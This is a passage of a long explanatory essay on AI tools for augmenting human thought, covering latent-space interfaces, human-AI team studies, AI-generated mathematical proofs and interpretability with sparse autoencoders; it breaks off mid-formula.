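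A simple bolding program would add pixels around the edges of a letter, which makes the letter taller and quickly fills in the triangle at the top of a capital "A." Professional designers make more complicated changes. In the bold version of Georgia that Carter and Nielsen show, the left stroke hardly changes, while the right stroke becomes much wider, but only on one side. The font tool learned several such adjustments. Besides lowering the crossbar of the "A," it roughly preserves a letter's height and thickens the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside.

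The tool also made obvious mistakes. As a letter became bolder, its edges grew rough and its serifs began to disappear, and many of the model's capital Qs had no tail. One reason may be that designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts differently, whereas the tool adds the same vector to both. Carter and Nielsen did not expect this technique, known as attribute vectors, to last, but they expected better methods to offer similar controls.

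### What else is in a smile

An attribute vector can also have unintended effects, which can be harder to see than rough edges. White computed a smile vector from celebrity photographs and used it in an online service that added and removed smiles. Adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, and removing one made it look more masculine.

White's breakdown of the photographs shows why. Smiling men made up 17 percent of the collection and smiling women 31 percent, while unsmiling men made up 25 percent and unsmiling women 27 percent. Men were therefore about 35 percent of the smiling faces but about 48 percent of the unsmiling ones, so subtracting the average unsmiling face from the average smiling face left a trace of the difference between women's and men's faces along with the smile.

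White duplicated some of the photographs until the groups were balanced, and the unwanted effect went away. He could do this because the collection had labels for sex. A vector for removing blur also brightened pictures, apparently because the people who labeled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. The collection had no labels for brightness, so White could not balance it by brightness. Instead, he used a program to blur a set of pictures and computed the vector from the original and blurred versions.

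Both repairs depended on someone noticing the error, and Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that nobody knew how to make sure an audit had found every such bias. This is a particular problem for tools meant to change how people think, because a user who absorbs "more smile" as a concept may absorb the error too. Programmers decided what "move" meant in Engelbart's system, whereas the meaning of "more smile" depends on the photographs.

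### Sketching a shoe

The second main example comes from *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016). The paper used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of one network that produces images and another trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Carter and Nielsen call the resulting interface an iGAN, for interactive GAN. One version learned from 50,000 pictures of shoes.

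A user draws a rough stroke, such as the outline of a sole, and the program looks for a point in the latent space whose image fits the stroke without changing the rest too much. It minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for how far the image departs from the strokes and the other equal to five times the squared distance from the starting point. Each update takes a tenth of a second or less. When the user in Carter and Nielsen's example fills in the sole, the whole shoe becomes narrower and sleeker, and black piping appears above the sole.

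Zhu and colleagues wanted to help people who cannot draw, since a clumsy edit in an ordinary image editor immediately looks fake. Carter and Nielsen saw a further benefit for shoppers, most of whom think of shoes in terms such as "size 11, black." With this interface, shoppers could practice thinking about a higher top or a sleeker toe, see the results at once, and swap ideas with friends. Carter and Nielsen did not test whether anyone used it this way.

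### Why a good interface may seem strange

Carter and Nielsen thought the best interfaces would build a subject's deepest principles into the operations people use. For example, physicists follow the rules of quantum electrodynamics as they draw Feynman diagrams. Richard Feynman mystified the audience when he presented his approach at a workshop in 1948, while Julian Schwinger, who used conventional algebra, won immediate acclaim. Physicists later found that the two approaches were mathematically equivalent but that Feynman's was more powerful.

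Carter and Nielsen concluded that a new representation often looks strange because it shows relationships people have not seen before. They were therefore suspicious of interfaces that beginners can use immediately. Engelbart was too, and compared such interfaces to tricycles. But Carter and Nielsen's examples, which include cubism and Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, are all successes. Physicists and artists have presumably dropped many strange, now-forgotten notations and styles, so strangeness alone is little evidence that an interface is good.

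The font tool falls short of this ideal, as Carter and Nielsen admitted. The model captures the principle of keeping enclosed spaces open, but the interface doesn't point it out. A user who makes an "A" bolder gets the lower crossbar whether or not they notice it. To that extent, the user outsources the difficult part of bolding to the tool. The user can quickly compare many versions of a letter and might work out the principle from them, but could also just pick the version that looks best.

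### Does the tool confine its users to the typical?

An interface that only produces recognizable shoes might also prevent users from inventing a new kind of shoe. Carter and Nielsen described most creative work as craft, in which a designer skillfully recombines existing practices, and they thought tools built on latent spaces suited this well. More rarely, an artist such as Monet or Picasso breaks existing principles and develops new ones. Carter and Nielsen conceded that a perfectly trained GAN could not directly help with this second kind of work, because it would only reproduce the range of images it had learned from.

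Carter and Nielsen had several replies. Artists were already making interesting work with GANs that were far from perfect. Designers could add operations that deliberately lead to improbable images or out of the latent space. A user could also give a model an input unlike anything in its training. When someone drew a spiral cat for pix2pix, a program that turns outlines into pictures, it produced a striking image that no photograph resembles. Finally, a powerful enough model might learn principles that people had missed. They asked whether someone exploring a model trained only on paintings from before cubism might come across cubism.

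Later research supports the reply about imperfect models, within limits. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step it would estimate which training image the noisy picture came from and move the picture closer to that image, making the next estimate more certain. Many real models don't do this because they process an image through small neighborhoods of pixels. One corner of the picture may move toward one training image while another corner moves toward a different one, so the finished picture combines patches of training images in a new way.

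Using this account, Kamb and Ganguli predicted the individual images that small trained models would produce. The predictions were very close, with a median r² of about 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but the figure fell to about 0.77 for a model with an added mechanism that lets distant parts of the picture influence each other. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) qualifies the theory. It compares models with different architectures, all trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, and concludes that neither the data nor the small neighborhoods can fully explain what diffusion models create. Even so, making a mosaic of existing patches is closer to skilled recombination than to discovering a new principle of painting.

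Other researchers deliberately made models depart from their training examples, an approach that *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021) surveys. Elgammal and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, trained a network to produce images that a second network would classify as art but could not easily assign to a known style. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) describes painting styles produced by a model trained without any human artworks. This makes the cubism question less fanciful, since a model can evidently arrive at a style without examples of it. But a new style is not necessarily important. Cubism mattered because painters and viewers learned to see in a new way, and none of these experiments measured such a change.

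### The prompt takes over

Carter and Nielsen wrote their essay before most people had used a generative model. When such models reached the public, people controlled them mainly by typing. About five years after the essay appeared, Linus Lee, a software developer who posts as thesephist, wrote that no other work better captured the potential of generative models to augment human intelligence. He called it "criminally under-discussed," especially among people building interfaces for models such as GPT and Stable Diffusion. In another post, he wrote that people without the right interface to a powerful AI system are like a mathematician without modern notation, and that chat is not the right interface.

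*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical reason for the change in image generation. GANs had compact latent spaces in which separate directions often turned out to control separate features. Diffusion models replaced them because they produced better and more varied images, but their latent spaces were much larger and harder to explore. Users were left with the variations they could describe in a prompt.

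Prompts have the advantage that language already covers an enormous range of concepts, so nobody has to build a slider for each one. Many people find it hard to write a good prompt, and even a skilled writer can only ask for what they have words for. A control taken from the model's representation could show them a variation they had never thought to name.

Gandikota and colleagues tried to restore such controls. For a prompt such as "picture of a monster," their program generates about 5,000 images and uses another network to convert each one into a list of numbers. It then finds the directions in which these lists vary most and trains a slider for each. The program can find 64 directions in under two hours on one high-end processor. The directions have no names, so the researchers had a language model compare pairs of images and label what each slider changed.

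People judged the SliderSpace images more useful than images from the same model without sliders 66 percent of the time. However, they never used the sliders themselves and only saw grids of finished images that the program had made by setting three sliders at random. The result shows that the images were more appealing, but not that anyone learned to think with the sliders.

### Recent tools and what their users gained

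*FontCraft* (Tatsukawa, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a direct successor to the font tool, let people use a slider that moves along a line through the latent space. When the user picks the best point on that line, the program chooses a new line to explore. Users can also redirect the search with a written description or an existing font, apply one letter's style to the others, and return to earlier versions. Tatsukawa, Qi and colleagues asked ten people to copy three letters from each of two target fonts, with up to seven minutes for each font.

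All ten participants said the system made designing fonts easy, and seven were satisfied with the results. On a measure of visual similarity, the participants' letters were about 4 to 5 percent closer to the targets than those they made with a simpler version that had only the slider. Two professional designers thought the system suited posters and logos, but they wanted it to stop distorting letters and to let them edit the shapes directly.

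FontCraft may be less suited to cognitive transformation than the 2017 tool was. A bolding control does roughly the same thing each time, so a user can learn what it means. FontCraft's slider changes meaning whenever the program proposes a new line, so the user has little to internalize beyond "better" and "worse." Written descriptions let users state an intention, but three participants said they first had to understand terms such as "bold" and "italic."

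When Tatsukawa and colleagues gave other beginners a freer task, some found ideas in the tool. One woman designing letters for a conference logo noticed that the central lines of the "H" and the "5" had faded by accident. She liked the effect and kept it, much as Carter and Nielsen had said artists did with imperfect GANs. But when she tried to use this new idea again in the "2", she couldn't, because she had no operation for repeating it.

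The interpretability company Goodfire has built an interface closer to the original idea. Paint With Ember, described in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), replaces the prompt box with a canvas. A second program separates the image model's internal activity into 10,240 recognizable features and groups the ones active in a picture into a few larger concepts. A user can drag a concept across the scene, make a boat less like a sailboat, or paint "animal opening its mouth" onto a dragon. These controls keep their meaning from one picture to another better than FontCraft's slider. After user testing, Goodfire limited text prompts to describing style because they could conflict with the painting in confusing ways, but it reports no test of what users learned.

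Researchers have begun to apply the idea to chatbots as well. MIT's *3 Questions* (2026) describes "neural transparency," an interface that lets people who design their own AI companion look inside its network before it produces any text. The interface is meant to help them anticipate how the companion will behave, a more modest goal than giving them new concepts.

Carter and Nielsen predicted that a research community would form around such work and hold its own workshops. One now exists, with broader interests than theirs. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which grew out of a workshop on tools for thought, lists changing how information is represented as one of several approaches. Others include systems that challenge users with questions and systems that structure their reasoning.

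Nielsen still thinks interfaces are the neglected part. He told Sina in March 2025 that designers could keep improving them for perhaps a century even if nobody built another model. His impression was that people were using about 0.1 percent of the capacity already there. He also said he enjoyed "deep research" systems, which take a question and return a report about ten minutes later. He valued this form of cognitive outsourcing because it let him pursue questions he would otherwise have dropped.

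Carter and Nielsen proposed judging such tools in the long term by whether creators used them widely, and whether artists developed remarkable new styles with them or scientists reached an understanding they could not have reached otherwise. The studies of SliderSpace and FontCraft measured the quality of the output and how people felt about the tools, but did not test whether users had learned a new concept. For the font tool, a researcher could ask people to embolden an unfamiliar letter by hand, before and after a few weeks of using the tool, and see whether they had begun to keep the enclosed spaces open.

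## The view that directing AI agents is augmentation, and the objection that people will soon add nothing

Engelbart's 1962 report gives delegation a large part in augmentation, and a defender of AI agents can take most of the argument from it. Delegating to an agent can still look like the automation he feared, because the person does less and less of the work. A designer using Carter and Nielsen's font tool decides on every change, whereas someone who delegates to an agent may decide only on the goal.

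### The Clerk and the helper

Engelbart compared the capability hierarchy to a network of contractors, and considered the layer of planning, supervision and record keeping necessary but also "a burden." He wrote that if the workers at the bottom somehow knew what to do and when, nobody would notice that the contractors above them had gone. A person has limited talent, and whatever goes into supervision is not available for the problem itself.

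An AI agent can take over a whole branch of this network. A biologist might ask one to clean a set of measurements, fit several models to them and report where the models disagree, leaving the agent to divide up the job. Engelbart listed the roles people play in their own systems, including policy maker, goal setter, supervisor, specialist, clerk and janitor. On the delegation view, agents take over the humbler roles and a growing share of the specialist's, while the biologist still sets the goals and makes the judgments.

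Engelbart also imagined a computer that did more than carry out commands. In the fictional demonstration, Joe's colleagues call their computer the Clerk because it can work with some of the meaning of their notes. When someone drafts a new statement in an argument, the Clerk looks for contradictions and repetition, points out weaknesses, and shows some of the effects on the rest of the argument. When Joe gives up on a problem, he leaves a "sentinel process" running to alert him if something turns up that might help solve it.

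Joe explains the arrangement by describing an inventor who subscribes to a shared workshop that comes with a specialist helper. The helper knows the manuals well and can follow complicated rules, but gets stuck at any step that needs a larger view of the situation. He then gives the inventor enough information to take that step, and continues alone until he reaches another. Joe adds that these steps often occur in the middle of a long routine that neither the inventor nor the helper has to understand as a whole.

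That remark helps defenders of agents because it suggests that Engelbart did not expect people to follow everything their systems did, as long as they could make the decisions that needed a person. Similarly, for the minute or so when Joe puts the computer "in the executive seat," he does not have to remember the rules of the analysis it is carrying out.

*Synthetic Expertise* (Fulbright and Walters, 2022) states that Engelbart never envisioned his artifacts doing any high-level thinking. That claim is too strong, because the Clerk finds the weak point in an argument, which is more than routine work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) contrasts Licklider, who wanted a computer to be like a colleague, with Engelbart, who wanted a tool. The Clerk is somewhere between a colleague and a tool.

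Tong identifies the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as the main heir to the tool tradition. Shneiderman rejects talk of AI "teammates" and prefers "supertools." He also treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other. A digital camera, for example, sets the exposure and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what the picture will look like. An agent could score high on both scales if its user could inspect its work and redirect it partway through, as with the white-box agents that Unger and Narayanan propose.

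The argument's weakness is that Engelbart's helpers were less able than the people they served. Joe remarks that the Clerk is much less intelligent than any human helper his group would hire, and the workshop specialist returns the hard steps because he can't do them. The inventor still makes the decisions only because the helper lacks the judgment to make them. Engelbart does not say in his report what the inventor should do once the helper understands the situation better than he does.

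### An interim of uncertain length

Licklider had considered that situation two years earlier, starting from a study of his own working day. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI* (Stefik, 2023) quotes the passage. He spent hours plotting graphs, and when they were finished, the relations were immediately obvious. He therefore proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between.

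Licklider thought this partnership would be temporary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together for a fairly long time before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

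Chess has already been through such an interim. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He lost his advantage in calculation because both players had machines to calculate for them.

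In 2005, an online tournament admitted teams with any mixture of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to examine particular positions deeply. He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer on its own and strong players with a worse process. The result is a good illustration of Engelbart's view that methodology and training matter as well as artifacts and native ability.

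The advantage faded in the following decade as chess programs improved. It is hard to say exactly when, because organizers held few such tournaments after the early ones, but a generous estimate is that the interim lasted about twenty years. Today, a person who overrules a top program is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, almost every game ends in a draw.

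Chess is unusually easy for a machine to take over completely because the rules define winning, so nobody has to choose a goal. A biologist's question, by contrast, can change halfway through the work. Chess shows that skill at directing machines can be decisive for a time and then lose its value, but not how soon that will happen in a field with less definite goals.

Fulbright and Walters propose a measure of how far the shift has gone. They call a system that does some of a person's thinking a "cog," and define the augmentation factor as

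*A*⁺ = *W*(cog) / *W*(human),

where *W* is the amount of cognitive processing each one does. If the cog does 80 units and the person 20, the factor is 4. If the cog does 99 and the person 1, it is 99. Fulbright and Walters expect the human part to become "vanishingly small" relative to the cog's and eventually to reach zero, when the factor would no longer mean anything. On this measure, a person is most augmented just before becoming unnecessary.

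The measure counts effort regardless of its purpose. If a mathematician spends one minute choosing a problem and an agent spends a week working on it, the mathematician gets a far smaller share, even though a bad choice would have wasted the week. Fulbright and Walters also add the person's processing to the agent's to get the pair's total, so a person can only increase it. But total processing is different from performance, and in experiments people often make the result worse.

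### When a person improves on the machine

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

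What researchers find therefore depends on the comparison they choose. Fulbright and Walters calculate the benefit of a cog by comparing the pair with the unaided person, and by that standard most of these pairs succeeded. Someone deciding whether to keep a person involved needs to compare the pair with the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Across the whole collection, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

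A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors but also spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Together they are right on

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*

of the questions. Someone who corrects half of the errors and spoils a tenth of the correct answers raises a 70 percent AI to 78 percent. The same person lowers a 95 percent AI to 88 percent, because there are few errors left to correct and many correct answers to spoil. The break-even point is about 83 percent. To improve on the 95 percent system while still catching half of its errors, the person would have to spoil fewer than 3 percent of its correct answers. As AI improves, people need better judgment about when to intervene just to avoid doing harm.

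The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, which are now outdated, and most of the tasks asked people to choose among given answers. Only 34 of the 370 results came from tasks in which people created something, such as text or images. These results tended to show gains, but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Tong's January 2026 review likewise reports that human-AI teams generally do worse than AI alone at making decisions but gain at creating content and formulating problems. People who direct agents formulate problems more than they choose among answers, so this contrast gives some support to the view that directing agents is augmentation.

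Studies show that people using a language model can do worse than the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 members of the public on identifying possible conditions in medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

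People added more when nobody had to decide whether to trust the machine. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined the separate diagnoses of physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 cases. The mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different mistakes. A person who is less accurate than an AI can therefore still improve the result, as long as they make different mistakes and the person has no veto over the combined answer. But stronger models leave fewer errors for people to catch, so the benefit may shrink.

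The models in these studies are much weaker than today's, and the tasks were short. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider their work at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, while two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

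With the score at 41.3 percent, the professional still did better on most of the projects. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so the remaining projects may not support the case for a human share for much longer. The index tests agents working alone and does not measure what a professional could add by directing one. People also still set the goals in the index, since each project begins with what a client wanted.

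Directing an agent usually includes checking its work, and the amount to check can grow quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review) doubled per developer, and the share of changes the firm later reversed did not rise.

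This is some evidence in favor of delegation, because the extra code was not so bad that developers had to remove more of it. But a change can stay in the code without anyone understanding it, and the number of reversals leaves out faults that developers repair later or never notice. If each developer must also review twice as many changes in the same working week, the time for each change falls by half. The firm could then have more working software while its developers know less about how it works.

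### Two routes to a proof

Engelbart counted both solutions and comprehension as gains from augmentation. Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case for comparing the two. A computer can check a proof with complete rigor, so mathematicians can judge whether a result is correct separately from whether they understand it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up," with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. On September 8, 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found a blowup, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, confirmed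 the result. The proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), OpenAI heard rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. The agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates. NPR puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

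No person could have supervised this work step by step. Reading the agents' output would take one person more than 3,000 years of full-time work, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. OpenAI's mathematicians chose the problem, provided the machinery and recognized the result. They were policy makers and proprietors in Engelbart's sense, and the agents did nearly all the work below that level.

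The result was a 166-page manuscript drafted by the AI. Two weeks later, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas fitted together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much."

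Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with heavy use of AI, including OpenAI's chatbot. They released their own results at almost the same time, earlier than planned. The results showed blowup under a smooth outside force for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The work built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao (2026) noted in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*.

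The mathematician Terence Tao could explain that approach within hours. In a post on September 8, Tao (2026) described how it builds a solution in stages. The construction starts with a flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The larger motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, just in time for the next stage to add an even finer one. The ripples barely disturb the larger motion that amplifies them, which helps keep the construction under control.

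Tao had learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone, which he called "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. The call is modest but direct evidence that Buckmaster understood the argument well enough to explain it to another expert, who then explained it to others. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent several weeks reworking what the AI gave them. Buckmaster told NPR that their papers were still not well written, but that the introduction had all the key ideas.

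The comparison does not show how much human involvement mattered. The two efforts proved different theorems, the people had different amounts of time, and Tao already knew the field. The efforts may not have been independent either. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admitted, while OpenAI denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs. If the agents did benefit from that work, people contributed more to OpenAI's proof than one would infer from the 88 hours.

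Martin Hairer, another leading mathematician, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes would be the next Clay problem solved. Of the gains Engelbart described, the agents therefore provided a speedier solution, not a solution to a problem that had seemed hopeless.

In this case, a faster answer may have been worth little by itself. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already knew from experience how well their fluid calculations worked, and that a proof either way would not radically change those calculations. Mathematicians valued the problem because attempts to solve it were likely to produce new methods. Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Buckmaster likewise hoped for "a new toolkit" that might eventually improve models of turbulence.

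### Three degrees of digestion

By November, there were more results to compare. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs, all of which had versions in Lean, by how "digested" they were.

Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a similar result for Navier–Stokes. People could follow its general strategy, which was to compute an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But Tao thought the paper still needed work to become a professionally written proof.

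The third proof existed only as an enormous Lean program, which Alpöge had generated with an unreleased AI model. It established the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians were still trying to work out the proof's strategy from the code. Tao expected this to take some time but was glad to have a human author to ask.

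These results don't fit either side of the argument neatly. The same two people took part in the readable proofs, and one of them produced the unreadable one, so having an expert involved doesn't guarantee comprehension. The Euler paper shows that heavy use of AI doesn't prevent it either. Comprehension seems to depend on whether somebody spends time turning the proof into an explanation. Alpöge gave mathematicians a solution to a problem that many had thought out of reach, but most of the work of understanding it remained to be done.

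Mathematicians can also learn from proofs that agents produce without them. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 100 solutions at once, and the website Proofs and Prompts collected first responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite techniques in two of the solutions. It replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it several times, but he was "stunned" to find it in both solutions because the two problems were so different.

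Sauer learned that a technique he already had could do more than he knew, which is the kind of gain Engelbart hoped for. He could learn this quickly because he had worked with the technique for years. A student reading the same pages might have seen only a correct argument. Tim Santens, who called one of the results "complete science fiction," expected mathematics as a discipline to undergo a "massive transformation." These reactions came in the first few days, so they are better evidence of surprise than of lasting understanding.

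### What people keep when machines solve the problems

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that OpenAI's agents really solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which lets mathematicians see why a statement is true, connect it with what they know and use its ideas elsewhere. Nobody used to be able to construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

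De Toffoli and Duede accept that a machine-checked proof gives certainty, but they think a real solution needs understanding as well. They acknowledge that lacking a complete proof is just as serious a failing as lacking understanding, since a mathematician with a grand idea and an incomplete proof can hold up a field for years. In Engelbart's terms, they count something as a solution only if comprehension comes with it, which is stricter than his own list. An engineer who only needs to know whether a design is safe could reasonably accept the logical proof alone.

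De Toffoli and Duede argue that even if AI agents came to write perfectly clear proofs, mathematics would still involve more than solving problems. Mathematicians also invent concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach. Some people recommend that mathematicians carry on as chess players did after Deep Blue, because the activity is worthwhile even when a machine can win. De Toffoli and Duede consider this an unnecessary concession, because winning was never the aim of mathematics.

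The reply is more convincing for understanding than for the other activities. If an agent asks a better question or finds a deeper connection, a person's inferior version adds nothing to mathematical knowledge. But an agent cannot understand a theorem on a person's behalf. If the aim is for people to understand the world, their understanding is part of the result, and no improvement in AI makes it redundant. Machines can help people understand, for instance by rewriting a proof until a reader can follow it.

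People would also still contribute goals. An agent might make excellent suggestions about which problems to attack, but whether people want the answers is still a fact about people. They also have to check that the agents have answered the right question. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians meant to ask.

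The objection is that people will stop improving the machine's solutions, and neither point shows that they will continue. A person may need only a minute to choose a goal, and an employer who needs only the answer has no reason to pay someone to spend years understanding it. The objection could therefore be right about most paid intellectual work even if people still had good reasons to think. In that case Licklider's interim would be over, but Engelbart's aim of better comprehension would still be worth pursuing.

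Delegation best fits Engelbart's framework when it leaves the person able to judge the result and set a better goal next time. Gaining that ability takes time, and competition leaves people less of it. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's announcement had forced him to publish before he was happy with the writing. Maynard thought the episode could have been a wonderful demonstration of collaboration. He was one of 25 Fields Medal winners who signed a statement criticizing the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results, but said the group would not advise it on how fast to produce them.

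## Reading and steering the inside of a learned model

Engelbart's 1962 report describes an "internal image" of a person's concepts, stored in a computer as a structure of symbols with many more dimensions than a screen. He thought it might be "nearly incomprehensible to the direct inspection of a human," except in minute pieces.

This did not trouble him, because nobody would have to inspect the internal image directly. A person would tell the computer what they needed to understand at that moment, and the computer would select the relevant parts of the image and use "standard translation rules" to turn them into a display the person could quickly grasp. If the person changed something on the screen, the computer would translate the change back into the internal image and catch some of the inconsistencies in the person's ideas.

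NLS later did some of this. A user could ask for the top two levels of an outline without seeing how the computer stored the statements. The programmers knew how the stored file was turned into what appeared on the screen because they had designed both.

A learned representation also can't be understood by inspecting it directly, but nobody designed it, so researchers have to discover the rules for translating it. Checking those rules is harder than it was for NLS, whose users had typed the text themselves and could tell when a view of it was wrong. A wrong rule for reading a neural network may produce a convincing display, and researchers have no original to compare it with.

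### Units with several meanings

An obvious way to read a neural network is to find out what activates each unit. By 2018, researchers could do this for image models with feature visualization, which starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to activate a chosen unit more strongly. Some of the images clearly showed one thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. But other units responded to things with no obvious connection, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

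One explanation is that a model learns more concepts than it has units. With one unit per concept, a layer of 1,000 units could represent only 1,000 concepts. A model can represent more by using a combination of units for each concept, which is a direction in the space of possible activations. Each unit then helps represent many concepts. The directions overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. It is a hypothesis, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that some researchers dispute the related assumption that concepts correspond to directions.

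In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found signs of superposition in ESM-2, a model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. At most 46 units per layer clearly matched a known biological concept, and together they covered 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou separated the same activations into directions, up to 2,548 directions per layer matched, covering up to 143 concepts. Some increase was likely in any case, because their method produces many more directions than there are units, so more would match by chance.

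In 2019, Shan Carter, who co-wrote the essay on the font tool, and several colleagues moved from studying single units to studying whole patterns of activity with the activation atlas. They recorded a layer's activity for a large collection of images, put similar patterns close together on a map, and drew a picture for each area. The part of the map associated with great white sharks contained something like the stitching on a baseball. This led them to predict that a baseball could mislead the model, and when they pasted one onto a photograph of a gray whale, the model classified the whale as a shark. However, the atlas showed only averages, and people had to work out what each picture meant.

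### Splitting an activation into features

Most recent attempts to read a model use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that researchers train on the model's activations. It describes each activation as a baseline plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of values in the layer's units and *b* is the baseline. Each *d* is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero.

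Suppose one layer of the complaint classifier had only two units, and an SAE had learned a baseline of (1, 2) and three features:

- delay: (0.6, 0.8)
- refund: (1, 0)
- thanks: (−0.6, 0.8)

A letter produces the activation (4, 6). Subtracting the baseline leaves (3, 4), which is 5 times the "delay" direction, (0.6, 0.8), so the SAE can describe the letter as "delay, strength 5." The first unit's value of 4 is not enough to identify this feature, because that unit contributes to all three features.

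But the same activation is also 6 × refund + 5 × thanks, because (6, 0) + (−3, 4) = (3, 4). Both descriptions fit perfectly. The SAE's training favors the one with fewer features, because it minimizes

(squared error of the description) + λ × (number of active features),

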